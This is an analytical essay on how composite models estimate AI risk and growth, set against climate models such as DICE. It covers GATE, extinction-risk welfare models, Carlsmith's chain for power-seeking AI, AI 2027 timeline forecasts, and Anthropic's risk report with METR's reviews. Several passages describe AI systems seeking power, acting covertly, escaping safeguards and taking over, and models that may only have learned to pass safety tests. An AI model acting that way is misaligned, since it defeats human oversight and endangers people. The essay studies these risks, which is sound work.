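X is the compute used to train the largest AI model, and the logarithm is to base 10. In GATE, AI can do 10% of tasks until X reaches 10^30.5 FLOP. After that, every tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points, until AI can do every task at 10^36.5 FLOP. An AI can also work longer on a hard task, and in GATE this is equivalent to up to about 300 times more training compute.

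The third module is a growth model much like the one in DICE:

Y = A × Z^0.65 × K^0.35

Output Y again depends on productivity A and capital K, but Z, the combined work of people and AI "digital workers", replaces the population. It has its own equation:

Z = (average of zᵢ^(−0.65))^(−1/0.65)

Here zᵢ is the number of workers, human or digital, on task i. Because of the negative exponent, the tasks with the fewest workers limit Z the most. If AI did half of all tasks in unlimited amounts and people did the other half as before, Z would rise only 2.9-fold. If AI did 90%, Z would rise about 34-fold. Economists call this kind of bottleneck a Baumol effect.

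Part of the output pays for more chips and research, which leads to more automation. A planner like the one in DICE divides output between consumption and the various investments.

### Where GATE's numbers come from

Erdil and colleagues give a source for every important input.

| Input | Default | Range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for full automation (FLOP) | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 | Comparisons with the brain and evolution |
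| Tasks already automated | 10% | 5% to 20% | Spending on computing, and a study of automation from 1987 to 2017 |
| Exponent for combining tasks | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Estimates for whole economies |
| Exponent on research spending | 0.14 | 0.06 to 1 | Mainly progress in Stockfish, a chess program |
| Compute to replace one worker on the hardest task (FLOP a year) | 10^24 | 10^22 to 10^26 | An estimate of the brain's processing speed, raised about 30-fold |
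| Yearly discount rate | 5% | 3% to 7% | Rates that governments use |

The input in the first row has the most influence on when automation happens. The figure of 10^36.5 comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system by comparing it with the human brain and with evolution. This is about 60 billion times the largest training run that Erdil and colleagues had on record. They take current trends to mean that compute grows tenfold every two years, so the eight tenfold steps between the ends of the range represent 16 years of progress. The evidence for this input is an analogy that no experiment has tested.

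Carrying a number from one field to another can cause problems, as the discount rate shows. Governments' rates of 3% to 7% apply to consumption and already allow for people getting richer. GATE applies its 5% to welfare, where it acts as a pure rate of time preference. If consumption grew by 20% a year, the Ramsey rule with GATE's other default settings would give a discount rate on consumption of 34%. A planner with a lower pure rate would probably invest even more in AI.

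Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the supply of training data, competition between companies, new kinds of work and technical progress outside AI. It treats physical and mental tasks alike, although a digital worker would need a robot to lay bricks. It reduces all progress in AI to one number, even though some advances make existing abilities cheaper and others create new ones. Some of these omissions make the model's growth too fast, and others make it too slow.

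GATE has no term for catastrophe. The closest is an optional setting in which the planner accounts for the risk that automation will stall before it reaches every task. AI never harms anyone in the model, so the planner has no safety reason to slow down. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, points out that people who invest in AI research ignore harms such as losing control of weapons, biological hazards and political instability. He adds that slowing development may therefore benefit society, but nobody can examine that possibility with the current version of GATE.

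### A $25 trillion recommendation

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in GATE's default run, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The launch post, *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), had given a figure of nearly $20 trillion a year and called it unrealistic.

Actual spending was far lower than the planner's $25 trillion. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the 2025 capital spending of the largest cloud computing companies at $416 billion, about a sixtieth of that figure. For 2026, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, totals the spending guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, notes that this is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, but it is still only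 3% of $25 trillion. The comparison is rough because the companies' figures include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out other investors and much research, but no plausible correction would close a sixtyfold gap.

Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap by assuming that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research and that automation has a 50% chance of stalling at 30% of tasks. The model's planner still invested around 15% of world output, or about $16 trillion.

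GATE can show what would be worth doing if its equations were true, but it cannot forecast what investors will do. Golub explains that a planner and a market would make the same choices if markets were sufficiently complete and the benefits of research did not spill over to others. But a company that automates an industry has to share the gains with customers and rivals, and few lenders would risk a quarter of world output on a comparison between computers and brains. Unlike real investors, GATE's default planner also knows in advance exactly how much compute full automation takes.

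Potlogea and Ho suggest several more reasons for the gap, including future regulation, taxes and the cost of robots, but say they cannot identify the main one. They take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, although they accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. An error in the model seems more likely, because the same default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

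They also worry that adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable would force the model to produce the answer they want. Critics of DICE have made much the same complaint.

GATE is more useful for conditional claims. Potlogea and Ho were surprised to find that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating about 50–70% of them. With all three optional restraints switched on, including one that stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks. These results depend on the exponent for combining tasks, which is better supported by evidence than the compute threshold. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions.

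### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University, included the danger that GATE leaves out. In a 2024 paper he imagines a society that can use powerful AI for as many years as it likes and then stop. While it uses AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but each year there is a 1% risk that AI kills everyone. Expected welfare after T years of use is:

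e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of surviving, where δ (delta) is the yearly risk of extinction. The second is the welfare from consumption that starts at c₀ and grows at the rate g. Extinction counts as zero welfare. After 40 years, the chance that humanity has died out is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. This is less than 40%, the sum of the yearly risks, because AI can cause extinction only once.

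Another year of AI makes people 10% richer but adds a 1% chance of losing everything. The planner therefore continues until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption:

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ = 10

Here u′(c) is the welfare from one more dollar. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, puts the value of a year of life today at about $250,000, or six times consumption. How quickly it rises from six to ten depends on the curvature of welfare, the same exponent φ that appears in DICE. With a high φ, extra consumption soon loses its appeal while staying alive does not. Solving the condition for different values of φ gives these results:

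| φ | Years of AI use | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or less | No limit | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.45 | 9 | 2.4-fold | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

With φ at 0.9 or less, the planner never stops. The chance of survival shrinks towards zero, but survivors' welfare grows faster than that chance falls, so expected welfare keeps rising. Few people would accept near-certain extinction on those grounds, which is a reason to doubt either the low value of φ or the use of expected welfare for such a choice.

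Estimates of φ conflict. GATE's default is 1.45, and Erdil and colleagues cite a review of US saving studies whose average implies about 1.7. Economists can also infer φ from how much more people pay for safety as they become richer, and Lashkari derives a range of only 0.3 to 0.8 from such studies. The first kind of evidence implies stopping after six years, while the second implies never stopping. Both kinds come from ordinary choices by people whose incomes differ by far less than 55-fold.

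The yearly risk matters just as much. If it were 2% instead of 1%, the planner would stop when a year of life was worth five times consumption. It is already worth six, so with φ at 1 or more the planner would not use AI at all. Jones chose 1% as an illustration, and the model can't show whether it is right. He also found that the planner accepts more danger if AI helps people live longer, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

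In a second paper, from 2025, Jones asks how much to spend on reducing the risk. American governments commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the yearly output per person of $86,000. But the best amount to spend also depends on how well the spending works:

best spending = $100,000 × (percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending)

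In Jones's central case, the best level of spending to reduce the risk of extinction from AI is 16% of output, or about $14,000 per person each year, which implies that 1% more spending cuts the risk by about 0.14%. Lashkari asks whether the cut might be closer to 0.01%, in which case the best level would be about $1,000. Nobody has measured how much spending reduces this risk, so this part of the model has the least evidence, but it strongly affects the result.

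Lashkari also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate spending on safety from the development of AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies develop it. Another objection is that both of Jones's models treat the choice as a single decision, although society can learn about the danger as it goes along. Counting extinction as the deaths of everyone now alive also leaves out whatever else would be lost.

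### When wealth has a ceiling

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare several futures in which AI takes over the most important decisions. In the best, AI shares human goals and the economy grows about as fast as computing power, which they put at 20–30% a year. In others, AI kills everyone, either immediately or later.

They find that a planner with a realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to prevent extinction even if it were unlikely. If the risk could not be cut to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop such AI at all. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

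The conclusion that AI may not be worth developing depends on whether welfare has a ceiling. In Jones's setup with φ at 2, welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Welfare today is 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Even for infinite wealth, the planner would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, because a six-in-seven chance of welfare of 7 is worth the same as today's 6. With φ at 1 there is no ceiling, so enough wealth can justify any risk short of certainty. The result of Weitzman's dismal theorem depended instead on whether welfare has a floor.

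Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their result can reverse if welfare has no ceiling, though even then the planner pays a lot for safety. Their main conclusion holds for a wide range of other inputs. But the evidence for a ceiling is the same mixed evidence as for φ, and nobody has observed how people value wealth thousands of times greater than today's. Growiec and Prettner also assume that an AI takeover would be permanent, which they justify by how fast AI improves. This assumption makes caution much more attractive than it would be if people could recover control.

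### Multiplying six judgements

Jones supposes a risk and asks what to do about it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he released in 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate the risk itself. He split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
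| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that seeks power but looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the estimate to more than 10%.

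The chain has no equations beyond the multiplication, but its steps range from computer science and economics to a final value judgement.

Small changes to every step can change the result substantially. If every probability were ten percentage points higher, with the last capped at 100%, the result would be about 13%. If each were ten points lower, it would be 1.6%. The two steps at 40% could raise the total the most, since moving either to 80% would double it. Making both of the first two steps certain would raise the total only to about 10%, so rapid progress in AI can explain at most a doubling of the original estimate. Anyone who puts the risk much higher must also believe that safety is harder, or human responses weaker, than Carlsmith believed in 2021.

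For those two steps he had arguments but almost no data. The researchers he asked to review the report had all read the same arguments, but their own estimates of the total ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a factor of almost four million. Writing out the steps made it easier to see where they disagreed but did little to bring their estimates closer.

Multiplying the steps can also mislead. Someone who forgets that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have happened will usually estimate too low, because if AI has already caused $1 trillion of damage, people are having trouble controlling it. A single chain also covers only one route to disaster and leaves out others, such as people deliberately using AI to kill, so its product is not the total chance of an AI catastrophe.

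### Forecasting when AI will write its own code

Other models estimate when the systems in Carlsmith's first step will arrive. The best known of these supported *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, forecast when AI would surpass the best human programmers and how much it would then speed up its own development.

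One version of the forecast extended a trend in "time horizons". An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that time horizons were doubling every few months. The forecasters put substantial weight on faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

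That assumption has a drastic effect. Suppose that the time horizon is now one hour and the next doubling takes five months. With ordinary exponential growth, the horizon takes 50 months to double ten times, to about 1,000 hours. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, it takes about 33 months. Any number of these shrinking doublings takes less than 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months in total, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in just over four years.

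The starting point then hardly matters, and the forecast depends mostly on the shape of the curve. If today's time horizon were a thousandth as long, about four seconds, AI would need ten more doublings to reach 1,000 hours. That would add 50 months to the exponential forecast but only 11 to this one.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), the blogger titotal criticizes the curve and much else in the forecast. Titotal argues that a model that guides decisions should have either a strong conceptual justification or a good fit to existing data, and that "this fails at both". The forecasters had some arguments for faster growth. For example, a system that can handle month-long projects may already have most of the skills that year-long ones require. But such arguments do not establish that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last, or that the pattern should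 continue without limit.

*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to the critique, accepts that the curve was unjustified but defends using such models because people have to make plans before good forecasts exist. The forecasters defended publishing their reasoning so that others could find the mistakes. They released an updated version in June 2025, which titotal thought answered only some of the objections, and a new AI Futures Model around the end of the year.

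The new model has 33 inputs and represents AI development in much more detail. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that it is still extremely sensitive to the shape of the curve. One input, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast date for an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2049. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. METR's alternative has only eight inputs and depends less on time horizons, which makes it easier to check, though a simpler model can leave out something important.

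The forecasts have since moved by much less than those 21 years. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates slightly further forward. The team felt somewhat more confident because it had improved the model and the evidence.

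People will be able to observe when an automated coder arrives, and until then new measurements of time horizons can provide evidence for or against the faster curve. But the two curves are similar at first. In the earlier example, they differ by only about a month and a half after three doublings, which noisy data can easily hide, and by more than four and a half years after twenty.

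## When does a combined model make its builders experts?

The AI Futures Project has corrected its model and answered its critics, but it can't yet show that its forecast dates for an automated coder are right. Whether the work has made its members experts on the future of AI depends on what expertise is. A philosopher, two sociologists and two psychologists have given accounts of expertise that apply here, and modelling teams do well on some parts and badly on others.

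### Three accounts of expertise

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposes in *Experts* (2001) that an expert in a domain has more true beliefs about it, and fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. An expert must also know a substantial body of truths and be able to use them to answer new questions. If nearly everyone is badly mistaken, someone who merely avoids a few of the common errors is not an expert.

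Goldman also separates the primary questions in a field from the secondary ones. One primary question is how much harm a ton of carbon dioxide does. Secondary questions are about the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. Someone who has read every damage study and can explain every dispute about them is an expert in a weak sense, even if their own estimate of the harm is far off. An expert in the strong sense must also be largely right about the primary questions.

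In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans define expertise by what experience enables people to do. They do not define it by truth, because governments often have to decide before scientists agree on what is true. People with contributory expertise can add to the science of a field. People with interactional expertise can hold an interesting conversation with its specialists and analyse their work, but cannot do that work themselves.

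Collins and Evans take their main example from north-west England, where fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the Cumbrian hills. The local sheep farmers had no scientific qualifications, but in some respects they knew more than the government's scientists about how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills. The best advice would have combined what the two groups knew. Collins and Evans argue that only one side needs interactional expertise in the other's field, and that side alone can then take responsibility for combining the two, so the farmers did not need to learn radiation science. The scientists should have combined the knowledge, but they seemed reluctant to learn from the farmers.

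The builders of an IAM mostly combine other people's expertise, which puts them in the scientists' position. They also resemble the managers of large scientific projects, who have what Collins and Evans call referred expertise. These managers cannot contribute to most of the sciences they coordinate, but they know from working in a related science what a real contribution involves. A scientist on one project complained that after two years the manager still did not understand what detecting gravitational waves meant. A manager replied, in effect, that running the whole project was technically harder than working in the lab.

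The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about experts, since Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement and Klein had studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Intensive care nurses meet both conditions, and some can recognise a dangerous infection in a newborn before a blood test detects it. People who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts may feel confident, but they don't meet these conditions.

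Kahneman and Klein add that most expertise is "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills but poor at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

Their conditions apply to intuition, whereas a model is a calculation and can be right about a case that nobody has practised on. But modellers rely on intuition where evidence is lacking, as Barrage and Nordhaus did when they added 0.5% to the damages. Nordhaus has never been able to learn from events whether an earlier adjustment of this kind was too high or too low. Experience in making such judgements can easily increase modellers' confidence but not their skill.

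A more practical definition would count as an expert anyone who can help laypeople with a subject. Grundmann rejects this definition in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* because a real expert may be unable to teach. It would also do little to support model builders' claim to expertise, because it counts help only if people come away with true beliefs. Officials plainly find the builders' figures useful, but an agency can find a carbon price useful even if it isn't true.

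### What a modelling team can know

A team that builds a climate model can learn consequences of the model's assumptions that nobody could see just by reading the equations. For example, with the other inputs in DICE-2023 unchanged, holding warming to 2 °C passes the cost-benefit test at a discount rate of 2% and fails at the standard 4.5%.

Builders can be experts on such conditional claims by any of the three accounts. They have many true beliefs about how the model behaves, and they can answer a new question by running it again. Their feedback is fast and clear, because a run takes seconds and other people can repeat it. They can still get a conditional claim wrong, since two programs that solve the same DICE-2023 equations give different prices for 2020.

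Schaumann (2023), in *What to expect of integrated assessment models*, thinks DICE is useful only for showing the effects of different assumptions, and that nobody should expect quantitative guidance from it. IMAGE, the Dutch process model, is suitable for projecting environmental impacts but not for questions about the whole economy. Schaumann would rather people expected less of the models than have modellers try to meet inflated expectations, and wants modellers to explain much more clearly how to interpret their results.

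Ruling out all quantitative guidance seems slightly too strict. A range of results can guide a decision if every defensible input supports the same choice. At all five discount rates that Barrage and Nordhaus tried, the price was at least $32, well above the $6 carbon price in their current-policy run. That is a reason to think current policy is too weak, although someone who trusted the much lower damages in FUND could still disagree.

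A model built only from a person's judgement can even be more accurate than that person. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment in which 29 clinicians used personality test results to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Lewis Goldberg, built a statistical model of how each clinician weighted the test's scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models used no extra information, but they applied each clinician's habits consistently, whereas people often reach different conclusions from the same facts on different days.

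Other research supports this. In a review of 136 studies that compared human judgement with mechanical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine, the rules did better in 63, people did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. So the fact that DICE returns its makers' assumptions is not a sufficient objection to it, because an economist who weighed the same assumptions without a model would probably do so less consistently.

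However, consistency removes only the random part of an error. If every clinician had given too much weight to the same scale, Goldberg's models would have done so too. Kahneman and Klein also say that a good mechanical rule requires an outcome that people can measure reliably and a body of similar cases. Neither exists for the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide or for an AI catastrophe. They warn that people often become confident because their information fits together, even if it is poor. The main purpose of an IAM is to make information fit together, so building one could make a team more confident without giving it better reasons to be.

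Modellers can also learn which assumptions matter most, though this knowledge is less secure. Gillingham and colleagues ranked productivity growth far above climate sensitivity, but their ranking covers only the inputs they varied, over the ranges they chose.

The range chosen for an input can change how important that input looks. In DICE-2023, tripling the damages roughly doubles the price, while lowering the discount rate from 5% to 1% multiplies it by fifteen, so discounting looks far more important. But Bilal and Känzig's estimate of the price rises about eightfold, from $149 to more than $1,200, when they measure damage using global instead of local temperature. If only one of two teams takes their study seriously, the teams will disagree about whether damages are nearly as important as discounting, even if both do their calculations perfectly.

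Modellers can know the answer itself for some parts of a composite question. They can know roughly how much warming a given path of emissions will cause, because climate scientists have tested the physics and new temperature data arrive every year. They can't know the price of a ton of emissions in the same way. They know more about it than almost everyone else, which meets the comparative half of Goldman's definition. But published estimates run from about $2 to over $1,200, so they probably don't know enough to meet the other half.

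### Five tests

These accounts suggest five things to check before treating a modelling team as experts on the answer.

The first test is whether each part of the model rests on evidence that specialists in the relevant field accept. This follows from Goldman's requirement that experts hold a substantial body of true beliefs.

The second is whether there is evidence for the links between the parts. Here the team needs interactional expertise in each field it draws on, or it will not notice when it has misused a result. A conversation with an oceanographer would probably have exposed the unexplained fall in the deep ocean's heat capacity between two versions of DICE.

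The third is whether anyone has checked the model's results against events, which is how Kahneman and Klein think people acquire skill.

The fourth is whether the team discloses how much the result changes with each assumption. Goldman points out that laypeople can rarely judge technical claims themselves, but can sometimes see that one side in a debate answers every objection and the other does not. Laypeople can only make that comparison if critics can find the assumptions and object to them.

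The last is whether the modellers leave value choices to the people entitled to make them. None of the three accounts gives experts special authority over what matters, and Collins and Evans want to keep expertise separate from political rights. But letting users change the discount rate isn't enough. *How uncertainty interacts with ethical values in climate change research* (Helgeson, Parker and Tuana) compares two models of flood risk in Louisiana. One estimates damage in detail, area by area, and the other only for large areas. Residents who care whether poor neighbourhoods bear most of the risk can't find out from the second model.

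Helgeson and colleagues also consider several versions of a model that fit past data about equally well but project different crop losses. Choosing a version with higher losses makes people less likely to be caught unprepared but more likely to spend too much on protection. Even a modeller who chooses on purely technical grounds favours one group's interests over another's, so it is better to say openly which kind of error the choice makes more likely.

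The table applies the tests to DICE-2023 and to three attempts to model AI: Epoch AI's GATE, Carlsmith's six-step estimate of existential risk, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts of an automated coder.

| | DICE-2023 | GATE | Carlsmith's six steps | Automated coder forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the parts | Good for the climate, weak for damages above 4 °C | Fair for hardware and output, weak for the compute that full automation needs | Mostly arguments, with little data | Good for past task performance, weak for the shape of the curve |
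| Evidence for the links | Good from emissions to warming, indirect from warming to output | Mainly an analogy from compute to automation | Judgement at each step | Partly judgement from test tasks to real work |
| Results checked against events | Temperature yes, price never | Yearly investment and growth can be | Early steps can be, the last at most once | Within a few years |
| Sensitivities disclosed | Yes, for the main inputs | Yes, with a range for each main input | Yes, since anyone can change a step | Yes, partly through outside critics |
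| Value choices left open | Discount rate yes, a single world region no | Discount rate yes, catastrophe left out | Yes, as a separate last step | Few arise |

None of the four passes every test, but some failures are more serious than others. A poorly supported input matters little if it barely affects the result. Coastal damage adds only $2 to GIVE's price of $185, so tripling that damage would raise the price by $4. But if full automation takes a hundred times more compute than is assumed in GATE, it arrives about four years later on current trends. The best use of disclosed sensitivities is therefore to find the inputs that most affect the result and check how good the evidence for them is.

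For DICE, those inputs include long-term growth and the damage function. For GATE they include the compute threshold, and for Carlsmith they are the difficulty of making AI safe and the chance that humanity permanently loses control. All of them are poorly supported. Good evidence narrows an input's range of plausible values, and an input with a narrow range can't change the result much. A composite estimate therefore tends to depend most on the inputs people know least about.

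Disclosure is also the easiest test to pass, and it can't make up for failing the others. Carlsmith's reviewers could see every step of the argument and still disagreed enormously about the overall probability.

### Does experience with climate models carry over to AI?

Few writers have applied the climate precedent to AI risk directly. GATE's builders borrowed the name and structure of an IAM. Jones uses some of the same welfare mathematics, as do Growiec and Prettner, and Golub, in a review of GATE, calls for including the harms that the model leaves out. These writers take up climate economists' tools but don't consider what the long argument about those tools implies for estimates of AI catastrophe.

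One reason for doubt is that AI has no equivalent of climate physics. When economists got the carbon cycle wrong, climate scientists had standard experiments that showed the error. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, whose estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI is the main source for GATE's threshold, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to test whether ever more capable AI systems would work against human control. She adds that good scores on companies' safety tests are hard to interpret, because training may only have taught the systems to do well on those tests. Temperature measurements don't have this problem, because the atmosphere can't be trained to produce better readings.

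People also react to forecasts about AI. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. If companies act on a warning and no disaster follows, the outcome doesn't show whether the forecaster was right about the danger or exaggerated it. Kahneman and Klein call environments with misleading feedback "wicked". Their example is a physician who correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid because he infected them by examining their tongues without washing his hands. Governments react to climate forecasts too, but the warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide does not depend on predictions.

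Finally, a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently takes away human control can happen only once, and years without one provide little evidence about how likely it is. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 90% if the risk is 1% and 99% if it is 0.1%. After ten such years, that person should raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to 52%, and after fifty, only to 61%. The two risks call for very different policies, and waiting is a slow and dangerous way to find out which is right.

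However, people can check many steps on the way to an AI catastrophe much sooner than they can check climate damages. Nobody will observe an economy at 3 °C of warming for decades. But GATE's default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which people can check against official figures in early 2028. Companies report their investment every three months, and researchers can measure how well a new AI system performs tasks within weeks of its release. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts twice in the first half or so of 2026, while DICE's 1992 projections were compared with the world of 2015, 23 years later.

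So AI forecasters have the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary, at least for compute, spending and task performance. They could become skilled at predicting these over a year or two. But if expertise is fractionated, that skill may not extend to predicting whether AI systems will seek power or how governments would respond. Measures can also stop being informative. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's assessment, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, so they can no longer distinguish a strong system from a stronger one.

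Climate modellers have also learned some things about method that should apply to any composite question, as Parson suspected in 1995. For example, anyone who followed the argument between Stern and Nordhaus would probably notice that GATE applies governments' discount rates to welfare instead of consumption. Economists who remember Weitzman's dismal theorem will look for a hidden floor or ceiling on welfare when a model recommends accepting either a large risk of extinction or none.

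This is close to referred expertise, and it has the same limits. Collins and Evans warn that scientists who speak about fields distant from their own nearly always rely on simplified accounts of how those fields work. A climate economist who wants to model AI needs machine-learning researchers for the same reason the builders of DICE needed oceanographers.

### A composite judgement without a model

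In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a 186-page assessment of the catastrophic risks from its AI systems. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

Rating the risk as low required evidence about machine learning, computer security and how well a company monitors its own systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument in eight main claims, with no single equation joining them. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A third is that if such misalignment has gone unnoticed, Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The subject of each claim is clear, but readers can't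 multiply "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely" to check whether the resulting risk is low.

METR, which tests AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

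Two people who agree on a model's risk for different reasons may disagree sharply about the next model. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, capable enough and able to get past the safeguards. In an invented example, one assessor puts these chances at 2%, 50% and 10%, and another at 20%, 1% and 50%. Both get a total risk of 0.1%. If the next model is certainly capable enough and nothing else changes, the first assessor's estimate rises to 0.2% and the second's to 10%. DICE-2016 had a similar weakness, since it projected reasonable temperatures without climate policy only because two errors cancelled.

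In this example, a formal model that attached a number to each claim could also help Anthropic and METR see where they differ and which new evidence would change the rating. The numbers would look more precise than they are, because nobody has measured the chance that a model is misaligned. They would still be useful if the assessors used them to compare their reasons and did not present the product of the numbers as a finding.

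METR's agreement also supports the rating less than it might seem to. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds nothing. METR's reviewers were far less deferential, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so any factual mistake in it would have affected both assessments. Their review is better evidence about the report's reasoning than about its facts. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, although it did neither.

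Criticism can improve a judgement like this even when no event can test it. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support a rating of "very low". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version as a result.

In November, METR published a further assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access to the company. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI systems that speed up AI research, but thought the models might already have passed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. So even people with access to the same confidential data could not settle whether the models had passed a threshold set in advance.

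Outsiders have little chance of settling the question for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The commercial motive is reasonable, but readers must then trust METR's judgement on the points where judgement mattered most. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent. Critics of DICE have had this kind of access from the start, because Nordhaus published the equations.
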